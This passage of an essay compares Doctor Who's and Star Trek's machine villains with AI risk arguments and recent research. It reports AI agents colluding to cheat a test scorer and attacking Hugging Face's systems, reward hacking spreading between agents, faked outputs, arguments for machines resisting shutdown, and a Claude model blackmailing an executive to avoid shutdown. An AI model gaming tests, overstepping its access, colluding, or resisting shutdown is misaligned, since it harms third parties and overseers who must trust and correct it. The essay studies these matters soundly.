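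Like the Borg, they want her to join them, but they have no implants, drones or machinery of their own, so on the definitions used here *Pluribus* isn't about AI or even cyborgs. Gilligan did state in the closing credits that humans made the show, but that concerns how he works and doesn't explain what the hive mind stands for.

Some viewers see AI in the series anyway. In *hive minds*, a post on a blog about machine intelligence, Salomons (2026) deliberately avoided other people's explanations and worked out his own. He took the series to be about algorithms that turn everyone into a "vapid, uniform paste", and more or less decided that the hive mind is AI, because a few private platforms are absorbing human knowledge and identity in much the same way. Someone who writes regularly about AI was likely to find it there, and he says that in 2026 he can't help seeing the show this way.

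His reading does identify a fear that the older villains can't easily represent. Nobody in *Star Trek* joins the original Borg because they are helpful. Salomons thinks Carol half wants to belong to something larger and is afraid of losing herself in it, and he recognises the feeling. He admits he recently asked an AI whether he would enjoy a particular video game, instead of spending twenty dollars to find out for himself.

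## Whether indifference makes them good models of machine intelligence

Of the three villains, the Cybermen of 1966 are the best model of a dangerous machine mind, because they let people die without wishing them harm. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued since the early 2000s that a very capable machine might do the same. Their argument is about a mind's goals rather than what it is made of, so it can apply to the Cybermen even though they aren't AIs. It applies poorly to the Daleks and only partly to the Borg.

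### From harmless goals to dead people

The argument starts from what Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't bring human values with it. He pictures intelligence and final goals, the things a mind wants for their own sake, as the two axes of a graph on which nearly every point is a possible mind. A machine could therefore be cleverer than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on one island, calculate the digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

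Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Some philosophers would call a brilliant paperclip-maker irrational, because a fully rational being would see that paperclips don't matter that much, and Bostrom doesn't need to disagree. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner.

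The thesis is only about what is possible. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents, with minds far more capable than any human's, could exist in our universe with more or less arbitrary goals. An economist who replied to a numbered summary of the argument on Econlib (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is almost all that the rest of the argument needs, but he found the other ways of stating the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

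A machine with a harmless goal can still have reasons to do harm. Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, and a machine can do little to reach them once it is switched off. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) concluded that people will have to design intelligent systems carefully even if the goals they give them are harmless. In a conference talk, later posted as *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), he said that a carelessly designed chess robot would try to copy itself onto other machines, steal resources and stop anyone who wanted to unplug it.

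The robot in this example resists being switched off because it can't play chess while it is off, not because it has a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro writes that his nine-year-old nephew understood the logic easily, whereas adults at some of his lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him.

Bostrom makes the same point but dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Many people fill out tax returns, he remarks, without any urge to do so, because it keeps them out of trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. He calls such aims convergent instrumental goals. Besides survival and resources, they include better technology, greater intelligence and keeping one's present goals from being altered. Even a machine with a modest goal may pursue them without limit. If told to make 32 paperclips,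 it could make them, then gather more resources to check the count, and keep checking for as long as nothing else served its goal better.

The last step is that people may be in the way. Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of AI, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you". It has another use for the atoms in your body. Nate Soares, a co-author of Yudkowsky's, adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a machine could kill people without having any use for their bodies. If it surrounded the sun with collectors to use all the light, everything on Earth would freeze. In a 1966 Cybermen story, the planet Mondas drains the Earth's energy because it needs the energy itself, which is a fairly close match.

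Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, offers comparisons from human behaviour. We don't hesitate to destroy an anthill when we build a motorway. People hunted the sea mink to extinction for what they could get from it, without setting out to exterminate the species.

Critics have attacked the middle step most directly. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems in Utrecht, objects that a program's goals have meaning only inside the space it searches. A chess program compares positions on a board, so it can't consider being unplugged. This seems right about chess programs, but it is less convincing about an AI agent that works with files, accounts and other computers, because such an agent can take its own shutdown into account.

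Bostrom himself cautions that a machine without the technology to exploit new resources may not gain enough from them to justify the effort of acquiring them, and that nobody fully understands the strategic problems of a machine facing rivals as powerful as itself. The argument shows that a powerful machine could destroy people without hating them, but not how likely anyone is to build such a machine.

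### Three plans

To see the difference between indifference and hostility, suppose a machine is choosing between three plans and scores each by how well it serves the machine's goal. Plan A harms nobody and scores 100. Plan B kills 1,000 people and scores 101. Plan C kills 10,000 people and scores only 60. The machine's choice depends on how much weight it also gives each death.

| Plan | Deaths | Score if deaths count for nothing | Score if each death adds 0.01 | Score if each death subtracts 0.01 |
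|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 1,000 | **101** | 111 | 91 |
| C | 10,000 | 60 | **160** | −40 |

A mind that gives deaths no weight picks B and kills a thousand people for one extra unit. A mind that counts each death as a gain picks C, giving up 40 units of what it otherwise wants to kill more people. A mind that counts each death as a loss picks A.

An indifferent mind is like Krail, the Cyberman at the South Pole. He would make no effort to add to the deaths on Earth, but they give him no reason to change his plans. A mind that wants people dead is more like a Dalek, especially the one in Van Statten's basement. The match isn't perfect, since Daleks also keep slaves and sometimes kill for practical reasons, but a Dalek would choose a worse plan because it killed more people, which an indifferent mind would never do.

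With these numbers, a machine picks Plan B if it loses less than 0.001 units per death, and also if it gains anything up to about 0.0046. Somebody who saw only the choice couldn't tell whether the machine was indifferent, a little kind or a little cruel, and the outcome for the thousand people would be the same in each case.

Indifferent and hostile machines behave differently when people can fight back. Suppose that retaliation takes five units from the machine if it kills anyone. Plan B now yields 96, so the indifferent mind switches to A and looks peaceful. The hostile one still picks C, with a score of 155. An indifferent mind is therefore easier to deter, but it will stay peaceful only while that serves its goal. Bostrom warns against relying on this. A machine whose goal is to calculate pi may cooperate with people for as long as that gets it more digits, but it would change its behaviour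 at once if it came to expect more digits from destroying them. The Borg treat Captain Janeway in much the same way in "Scorpion", keeping their bargain until the danger has passed.

How much a machine would need to care about humans to spare them depends on how much it would gain by killing them. In the first long comment on Soares's post, a reader named Paul guesses that killing humanity would increase a superintelligence's resources by only about a billionth or a trillionth. If a plan that killed everyone yielded a billionth more than one that spared them, a machine that counted each death as a loss of just one ten-billionth of a unit would have no reason to prefer it. Paul points out that people spend far larger shares of their wealth on things like preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks a machine might well care about us a tiny amount, and that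 this could be enough for it to spare us.

Paul still thinks an AI takeover would have around a 50% chance of killing billions of people. But he expects the deaths to come from wars between AI systems, from weaker systems that have to fight people for control, or from machines whose goals are incompatible with our survival. He considers complete indifference a less likely cause than any of these. Soares replies that he was only explaining why an AI that cared nothing for us would kill us, and that getting a machine to care even slightly is almost as hard as getting it to share our values in full.

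If Paul is right, the Cybermen illustrate a possible danger but not the most probable one. The example also shows why even a little concern matters so much. None of these villains' stories explore this, because their machines and monsters care either a great deal or not at all until somebody restores their feelings.

### The Borg and useful people

The Borg who cut out the section of the Enterprise's hull they wanted, with eighteen people inside, could be choosing plan B. The Borg who turned Picard into Locutus could not, because they ignore deaths but count people whose bodies or knowledge they can use, and the table has no column for such people.

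To represent the Borg, the example needs a fourth plan, D, which kills nobody, assimilates 1,000 engineers and yields 90 units. The first three minds would each prefer another plan. A mind that gained a further 0.02 units from each engineer would score D at 110 and choose it over A, B and C. The same mind would ignore the Kazon, whom the Borg consider unworthy of assimilation. It values people for what it can gain from them, so it is neither hostile to people nor indifferent to them in general.

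Even the mind that avoids deaths, which seemed safe, would choose Plan D if D yielded 102 units instead of 90, since assimilation leaves everyone alive. A machine strongly averse to killing can still do something appalling that its designers forgot to mention. Eden calls this a subtler kind of indifference, which comes from not knowing what people value. A well-meaning superintelligence that understood pleasure but not freedom might decide that keeping everyone on hallucinogenic drugs was best for humanity.

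Soares raises a similar possibility in his reply to Paul, that a machine that cared a little about something resembling humans might make an improved imitation of us instead of leaving us as we are. Krail's offer of a life on Mondas without disease or emotion is very like this, so he is less purely indifferent than his remarks about deaths suggest.

The Borg are also somewhat more interested in culture than their popular description suggests. Their standard announcement includes the sentence "Your culture will adapt to service ours", so they recognise that other people have a culture and see it as something to use. The early Cybermen fit the description better, and so does Bostrom's pi-calculating machine, which would have no reason to share what he calls "a taste for refined culture". Either might still study a culture closely if that helped it achieve its goals.

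### The gains and costs of linked minds

What the Borg want is a separate question from whether they are a good model of how machines might think together. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes three ways of surpassing human intelligence. A machine might think as we do but much faster, or it might think in ways that we can't. Many smaller minds might also work together so well that the whole far outperforms any existing mind. Bostrom calls this a collective superintelligence.

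A collective is best at work that it can divide, and it improves by adding members or organising them better, according to *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's guide. Adding members can't provide all the advantages of speed. Someone who worked ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. Large organisations also tend to react slowly. If a customer steals chewing gum from a shop, an employee can react immediately, but the company did its collective thinking about such thefts months earlier, when it decided where to put its staff.

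Readers of the guide disagreed about how much a collective gains from extra members. One estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and blamed poor organisation, since nobody can read or recognise most of what so many scientists produce. A physicist replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Many laboratories could do the first experiments on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, but a few years later a publishable experiment was "insanely hard". A better-organised machine collective could gain a lot if the first reader is right, but it would still run into harder problems, as people do, if the physicist is.

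Anders Sandberg, who later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers in *We, Borg* how someone might build a hive mind. He calls such a being a "borganism" and its members "units". He finds rough precedents in ant colonies, in multicellular bodies and in the human brain, whose two halves exchange so much information that we experience them as one mind.

Whether a group forms a single mind depends mostly on how much information passes between its units. Sandberg estimates that speech and body language carry roughly 10 to 100 bits a second, while the connection between the halves of the brain can carry about ten billion. People who communicate by talking remain a group, but somewhere between those two rates a group may start to become one mind. He suspects there is no sharp boundary.

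The pattern of connections matters too. If each of 1,024 units were linked directly to every other, the collective would need 523,776 links, and doubling its size would roughly quadruple that number. One alternative Sandberg suggests is a many-dimensional cube, in which each unit would have only ten links. The total would be 5,120, and a message would never need more than ten steps to reach any unit. Without some way of limiting links, units would spend so much time keeping up with one another that each new member would eventually reduce the work done. The Borg never seem to have this problem on screen, although they have billions of drones.

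A well-connected collective could pool its members' skills, catch their mistakes and divide a large problem among temporary teams. Sandberg thinks it might avoid a common weakness of committees, in which the most gifted member holds back out of politeness. He suggests that a unit like the Borg Queen could organise the others and settle disputes, though he isn't sure a hive mind would need one.

The drawbacks of a hive mind come largely from the same connections as its benefits. A harmful idea could spread through it extremely fast, much as a computer virus does. The plan to send Hugh back to the Borg with an unsolvable problem in his head relies on this. A collective that suppresses dissent may lose touch with reality. Members that keep some independence may take the benefits and leave the work to others, and if they gain from this, the habit will spread too. Sandberg also worries that the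 collective's goals might drift from what its members wanted when they joined.

Forced assimilation is the least plausible part of the Borg as a model of machines. Sandberg thinks unwilling members might cause more trouble than their extra brainpower was worth, unless the collective first wiped their minds, which would destroy what they knew. It would do better to raise new units or copy existing ones. Software is easy to copy, so a collective of AI systems could grow enormously without capturing anybody. The reading group's guide notes that people could duplicate a digital mind as often as they liked, and that the copies could share memories and might have the same goals because of their shared origin.

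Such a collective might also have no equivalent of a drone. Bostrom suggests that software agents which swapped memories and skills could be more like a "functional soup" than a society of separate persons, and that it might make more sense to count goals than bodies. Danaher, who defends the idea of hive-mind societies, distinguishes rational unity, in which a group reasons and acts as one, from phenomenological unity, in which its members share experiences. The Borg have both, and a newly assimilated drone hears everyone's thoughts. A set of AI agents could have a good deal of rational unity without any shared experience, and the argument about machine collectives does not require the agents to be conscious.

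Sandberg also explains why the Borg might look so cold. People smile and frown because others can't see what they feel. Units that shared their moods directly wouldn't need to, so a hive mind might have a rich emotional life and still seem blank to an outsider. Facial expression, or the lack of it, is therefore weak evidence of whether a mind cares about others. A hive mind might also regard individuals as too small to count as real beings, and notice only other hive minds. Sandberg calls this the classic villain's view and sees no particular reason why a collective would have to hold it.

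### Machines that learn from human writing

Most of these arguments date from before people could talk to a language model. Krail asks what the word "feelings" means, but no current chatbot would need to. Chatbots learn from human writing, so they can discuss grief, explain a joke or suggest what to say to a friend whose father has died. Someone might reasonably conclude that the emotionless villains are out of date.

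The usual reply is that understanding a value differs from holding it. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2012, drawing on the philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. A confidence trickster may understand loneliness better than most people, and he uses that understanding to choose his victims. The Cyber Leader in *Earthshock* exploits the Doctor's fondness for Tegan in the same way. A machine that became much better at understanding people without coming to care about them would be more dangerous than Krail.

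This answers the objection but leaves open whether the training that gives models their understanding also gives them some of our values. Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. Its designers might succeed in giving it a particular goal, it might inherit motives from a human brain copied into a computer, or it might pursue the means that serve almost any goal. Language models fall between the first two. Developers train them to be helpful, and they start from human writing, which is very different from a copied brain but also from an arbitrary goal such as counting grains of sand.

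In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a little care won't be enough. A machine that acts nicely 95 percent of the time isn't necessarily 95 percent nice, because it can have many different reasons for behaving well. *Niceness is unnatural* adds that human kindness depends on many details of how people are made. A mind made very differently might end up with something we wouldn't recognise as kindness. Power might also corrupt it in a way nobody had thought to guard against.

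Those are reasons for doubt rather than proof. According to a Lawfare review, the book's central thesis is unproven because it depends on questions that Yudkowsky and Soares can't settle, such as how hard it is to achieve alignment, which means getting an AI to have the goals that people intend. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle that question either, because if a clever machine can have almost any goal, it can have a kind one. A model might talk fluently about feelings without caring, but that possibility isn't enough to conclude that it doesn't care.

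### The enemy with good manners

All three villains are easy to recognise. They have harsh or layered voices, announce what they intend to do, and usually walk or glide quite slowly towards their victims. In *Borg... sounds swedish* (1997), a mailing list post written the day after he saw *First Contact*, Sandberg complained about what he called the "Dalek Syndrome", the habit of moving slowly enough to be an easy target while saying that resistance is futile. He thought the Borg would be practically invincible without it. He added that they could probably assimilate more people if they were nicer about it and used some guile, but they would then be too subtle to make interesting villains.

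A real machine wouldn't have to entertain an audience. Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a superintelligence with advanced technology would not need marching robot armies. One that was still weaker than people would have good reason to seem friendly. The summary on Econlib lists persuading its programmers and gaining control of resources among the useful means. Someone who has learned from television that dangerous machines sound like Daleks might be slow to suspect a system that is patient, funny and always available.

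The objection that a dangerous machine might be charming is serious, but it applies more to the villains' costumes and voices than to their motives. The Cyberman Krail is fairly courteous, and the argument about indifference would work just as well if he were charming. *Doctor Who* also showed Daleks pretending to serve humans, in *Victory of the Daleks*, but people remember the extermination better. An image that warned people about charm would need to show the machine helping for most of the story, with no sign that anything was wrong, and would be hard to merchandise.

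### Villains in a serious argument

Eden, who wrote for policy makers, worries about the opposite effect, that film villains make people dismiss the danger. Nearly all careful writers on superintelligence reject the idea of a robot uprising, but critics keep attacking it as though those writers believed it. Some have attributed film plots to people who had expressly disowned them. Eden says this confusion has often derailed the debate.

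Eden gives examples of this but doesn't measure how common it is or whether it changed anyone's mind. The report mainly criticises *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, and doesn't mention the Borg, the Daleks or the Cybermen. It also credits some fiction with improving people's understanding, and prefers *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* for their subtler machines. It most warmly recommends *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, in which a careless beginner enchants a broom and can't stop it, even though the broom bears nobody any ill will.

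A Dalek is a poor teaching aid because it suggests that a machine must hate us to be dangerous. The first Cybermen are much better because they are dangerous without hating us. Yudkowsky and Soares also use fiction. In "Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares tells a parable about engineers who assure one another that an AI's values will be complex. The AI, which never has any feelings, then burns everyone on Earth for fuel and fills the galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch. Soares wants to show that complexity isn't the same as value, and he needs the story because the argument sounds like a quibble without it.

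Anyone who uses one of these villains as a model of machine intelligence should probably say which version they mean. "Like the Borg" could refer to indifference, greed, conformity or a jealous queen. A comparison to the Cybermen of *The Tenth Planet*, who need Earth's energy and don't mind what happens to humans, is clear enough to use.

### How alien is alien?

Bostrom argues that an AI could be less human-like in its motives than any creature from another planet. An extraterrestrial would be a product of evolution, so it would probably care about food, injury, reproduction and perhaps its reputation, but a machine needn't care about any of these. By this standard the Borg aren't very alien, although Sandberg liked them because they were "a truly alien kind of alien", something he thought unique in popular science fiction. The Borg have a nursery, the Cybermen want to survive and the Daleks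 are loyal to their own kind, so all three fall within the small range of possible minds where evolution placed humans.

People may differ less from the machines they have actually built than either comparison suggests. A language model didn't evolve and has no body to protect, but nearly everything it has learned came from people. Anyone who calls it alien is predicting that its motives will surprise us, and we don't yet know how often they will. The word can also make faults with ordinary causes sound exotic, such as when a system flatters its users because people rewarded it for flattery.

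A more human machine wouldn't necessarily be safer. Eden dismisses malevolent AI as implausible, arguing that malice is a human trait with no reason to appear in a machine on its own. But a language model could learn malice from human writing, which contains a great deal of spite as well as kindness. The text that these models learn from very probably includes the Daleks' lines.

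## How real groups of AI agents compare with the fictional collectives

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is probably the closest thing so far to a machine collective. Hundreds of AI agents divided up the labour, and some ruined their own chances to benefit the rest. But they also gave themselves names and got in one another's way, and their only aim was to get a pass mark.

### The attack on Hugging Face

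OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant each to work alone. Faults in the test made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. In the process they noticed one another. One agent set up a message board, and another found it and wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

The fullest outside account of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

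The agents were apparently trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, they had a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to check how they had got those answers, and they hoped to find clues on Hugging Face's computers about how to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have handed in their answers on the first evening and passed.

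This account rests mainly on the messages and on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. The transcripts were so long that METR used AI tools to read much of them, and it says these tools are often unreliable. At least 96 transcripts also contain outputs the agents faked, though METR noticed only small trials of the technique. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential details, but METR says it lost nothing important to its conclusions.

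### Goals, messages and orders

A Borg drone has no goal apart from the collective's. The agents started with separate tasks and cooperated because one general way of cheating would help each with its own task.

Some of the agents did more to help the group than self-interest would explain. They ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information, and they called the group the "collective". METR found a general inclination to help "peers" in the agents' reasoning. A Borg drone would do the same under compulsion, but these agents had volunteered or been persuaded by another agent.

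The agents communicated in writing, averaging about 58 messages and files each over five days, which is busy for an office but almost nothing for a hive mind. By Anders Sandberg's measure, they were a group rather than a single mind. An agent knew what another had discovered only if it had read the message. The agents developed signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid spoiling one another's work, but these didn't always prevent conflicts.

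The agents also had leaders. One took over the research notes of the agent that had founded the board. It had the same impossible task as the founder but a larger budget, and it became the main coordinator. "We should build [a way to delegate], not own everything," it reasoned, and it sent out about a tenth of all the board's assignments while it was active. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that started with this one.

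The attack eased on 12 July, after many agents' runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator METR had identified. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, so it isn't clear how much the loss of the coordinators mattered. The Borg of "Q Who" have no leader, so they would not have been vulnerable to such a loss.

One model produced the behaviour of nearly all these agents. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, writes in a summary with the same title that an internal OpenAI model was the main one involved and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents were therefore more uniform in makeup than the Borg, but they varied more in what they did. They became coordinators, recruiters, researchers and volunteers, depending on their tasks and remaining budget.

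### Who joined

Tens of thousands of agents took no part in the attack, but this is weak evidence of their character because most of them probably never found the board. About 500 agents that did use the board also stayed out, though some of these may have finished before the attack began. The 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started provide better evidence. More than 90% of them quickly joined, although some may have soon moved on to other things.

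The agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was unethical and outside their task, though at least one refused, reasoning that what another was doing was malicious. The Cyberman Krail has to ask why he should care about two dying astronauts, whereas most of these agents could state the objection and went ahead anyway, which makes them harder to place on a scale from indifference to hostility. They had no quarrel with anyone at Hugging Face but wanted information from its computers, much as the Borg of "Q Who" wanted a piece of the Enterprise. This fits the argument from indifference quite well.

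Recruitment was the closest parallel to assimilation. The main coordinator appointed some long-running agents as recruiters, which looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part in the risky experiments. One recruiter argued that its target had already spoiled its own chances, so there was "NO scoring value loss", and ended with "please honor commit". Unlike the Borg, who capture people and assimilate them by force, the recruiters METR describes used persuasion. Their recruits were agents of the same kind and kept their names and their own reasoning.

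Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Their attempts to falsify records were aimed at the scorer.

### How cheating spreads

An investigation after the event can't establish that the agents changed one another's behaviour, because the agents that found the board might already have been inclined to cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents change one another's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

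Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade code written just to get past the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated.

Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

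The design closest to a machine collective used 12 networks of 256 agents each. An agent could see the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without any marks of approval. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. In the networks where the honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

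So separate agents with no common mind influenced one another just by looking at one another's work, though the influence didn't reach all of them. Even in the quiet networks, about 70% of the agents in the last round followed the rule, and when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating stayed at 12%.

Two things could explain the copying. An accepted cheat may work as permission, since agents often gave the acceptance as their reason. It also gave them code that passed when every correct solution had failed. Either could happen among people, and Vaid draws on research about how people break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it. The Borg also learn from one another, but a drone doesn't need to be persuaded that something is allowed.

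Unlike assimilation, the effect wore off. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The figure dropped to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. On the second problem in the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The models never changed during the experiments, so the influence lasted only as long as the agent could see the relevant text.

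Vaid ran most of the experiments, including the networks, on a single OpenAI model, and other models behaved differently. In 84 cases, Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and it reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to agents in general. But the experiments show that testing an agent alone can miss how it will behave in a group.

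### Similar answers from separate models

The phrase "hive mind" also appears in research on a different subject, the similarity of language models' writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 100 open-ended requests of the kind people make to chatbots and had each of more than 70 models answer each request 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale with a maximum of 1. Answers from a single model to a single request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

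Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba generated the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." When models from many companies were asked for a metaphor about time, most described it as a river, and a smaller group described it as a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity scores exaggerate the effect. Any two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which makes them look similar even if their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. The original paper's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

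They also counted the metaphors in 750 answers about time from 15 newer models. Of these answers, 80.5% compared time to a river, 13.6% compared it to a weaver, and the rest used a long list of rarer images. But time was among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the 12 they tried. Neither paper compares the models with people, and quite a few people would probably compare time to a river too.

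Similar output isn't evidence of a shared mind. The models in these studies answered separately and exchanged nothing, like pupils who learned from the same textbook and give the same answer in different rooms. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data and training on text written by other models as possible causes, but neither is established. A group with a shared mind might produce very varied work, as the two halves of a brain do when they control different hands. One way to test for a shared mind is to cut the connection between the group's members. The agents at OpenAI could not have continued their joint projects without the message board, but the models that described time as a river were not connected in the first place.

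However, the similarity between the models' answers is relevant to the fear of cultural absorption. Jiang and colleagues worry that people who keep reading similar answers will come to think alike. This is plausible, since about 15% of the open-ended requests in their collection asked for ideas, but they measured the models' answers and not their effect on readers.

If language models do make people more alike, the process will look very little like assimilation by the Borg. The models have no separate culture to impose, and their images come from human writing. Wertheim argued that a collective which absorbed many species ought to grow more varied. Language models have absorbed an enormous variety of writing, yet on some subjects they return only a narrow selection of it. People could become somewhat less varied by accepting a convenient first answer, but they can also ask for a different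 one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied.

### Hostile machines in the training data

Nation, Pedler and Hurley could not have foreseen that companies would train AI on text that includes their villains' lines. A language model learns by predicting what comes next in its training text. If most of the machines in that text lie, scheme and refuse to be switched off, a model acting as an AI may do the same. The villains could then influence AI directly, regardless of their effect on viewers.

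Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by training four versions of a fairly small model from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents, about 1% of the total. AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The researchers then had each model choose between two actions in thousands of situations, where one action served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' intentions. Only some of these situations were like those in the invented documents.

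| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered by the documents | Bad choices, other situations | Bad choices in covered situations, after training as an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary, with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the models also had an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. The good examples had by far the largest effect, which lasted through the later training. The bad examples had surprisingly little effect, raising the figure by six points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Choosing at random would score 50%. After training as an assistant, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early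 exposure may make bad behaviour easier to train away.

When the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of basic training, the figure rose to between 67% and 74%. It was still about 42% after training as an assistant, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

None of this evidence separates the effect of fiction from that of other kinds of writing. The invented documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction passages and film plots. The filter removed discussion of AI companies and safety research along with the stories.

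In a separate test, Tice and colleagues added thousands of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kindly AI, among them a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast artificial companion. The stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dilemmas. Most of a story is about other characters and the plot, so a model learns less from each page about what an AI should do.

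Anthropic has used fiction to improve its models' behaviour. Earlier Claude models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a test where an AI learns that the executive about to shut it down is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues write in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They trained models on invented stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave. The stories weren't about blackmail, but bad behaviour in tests of this kind fell considerably. Combined with documents about the constitution, such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

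That last figure doesn't show how much the stories contributed. The two teams also used different models, tests and stories, and any of these differences could explain why fiction worked better for Anthropic. In Tice and colleagues' stories, the AI was often a minor character with no hard decision to make.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) presented a "most likely" explanation as a finding. Kutasov and colleagues had added portrayals of good machines to the training text, but they hadn't tested whether removing the evil ones would stop the blackmail. The success of their remedy is only indirect evidence that the evil machines were the cause. They also noticed that Claude behaved worse in one test when the scenario gave the AI a different name, which suggests that it was falling back on a general idea of what AIs are like.

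Neither team tested the Borg, the Daleks or the Cybermen separately. Tice and colleagues' filter had a list of 32 fictional machines, and they give HAL 9000, Skynet and GLaDOS, the murderous computer in the *Portal* video games, as examples. The filter also removed any document that contained a word such as "robot" and a word such as "evil". It would therefore have removed a page that called the Daleks evil robots, but might have kept one that correctly described them as mutants in armoured casings.
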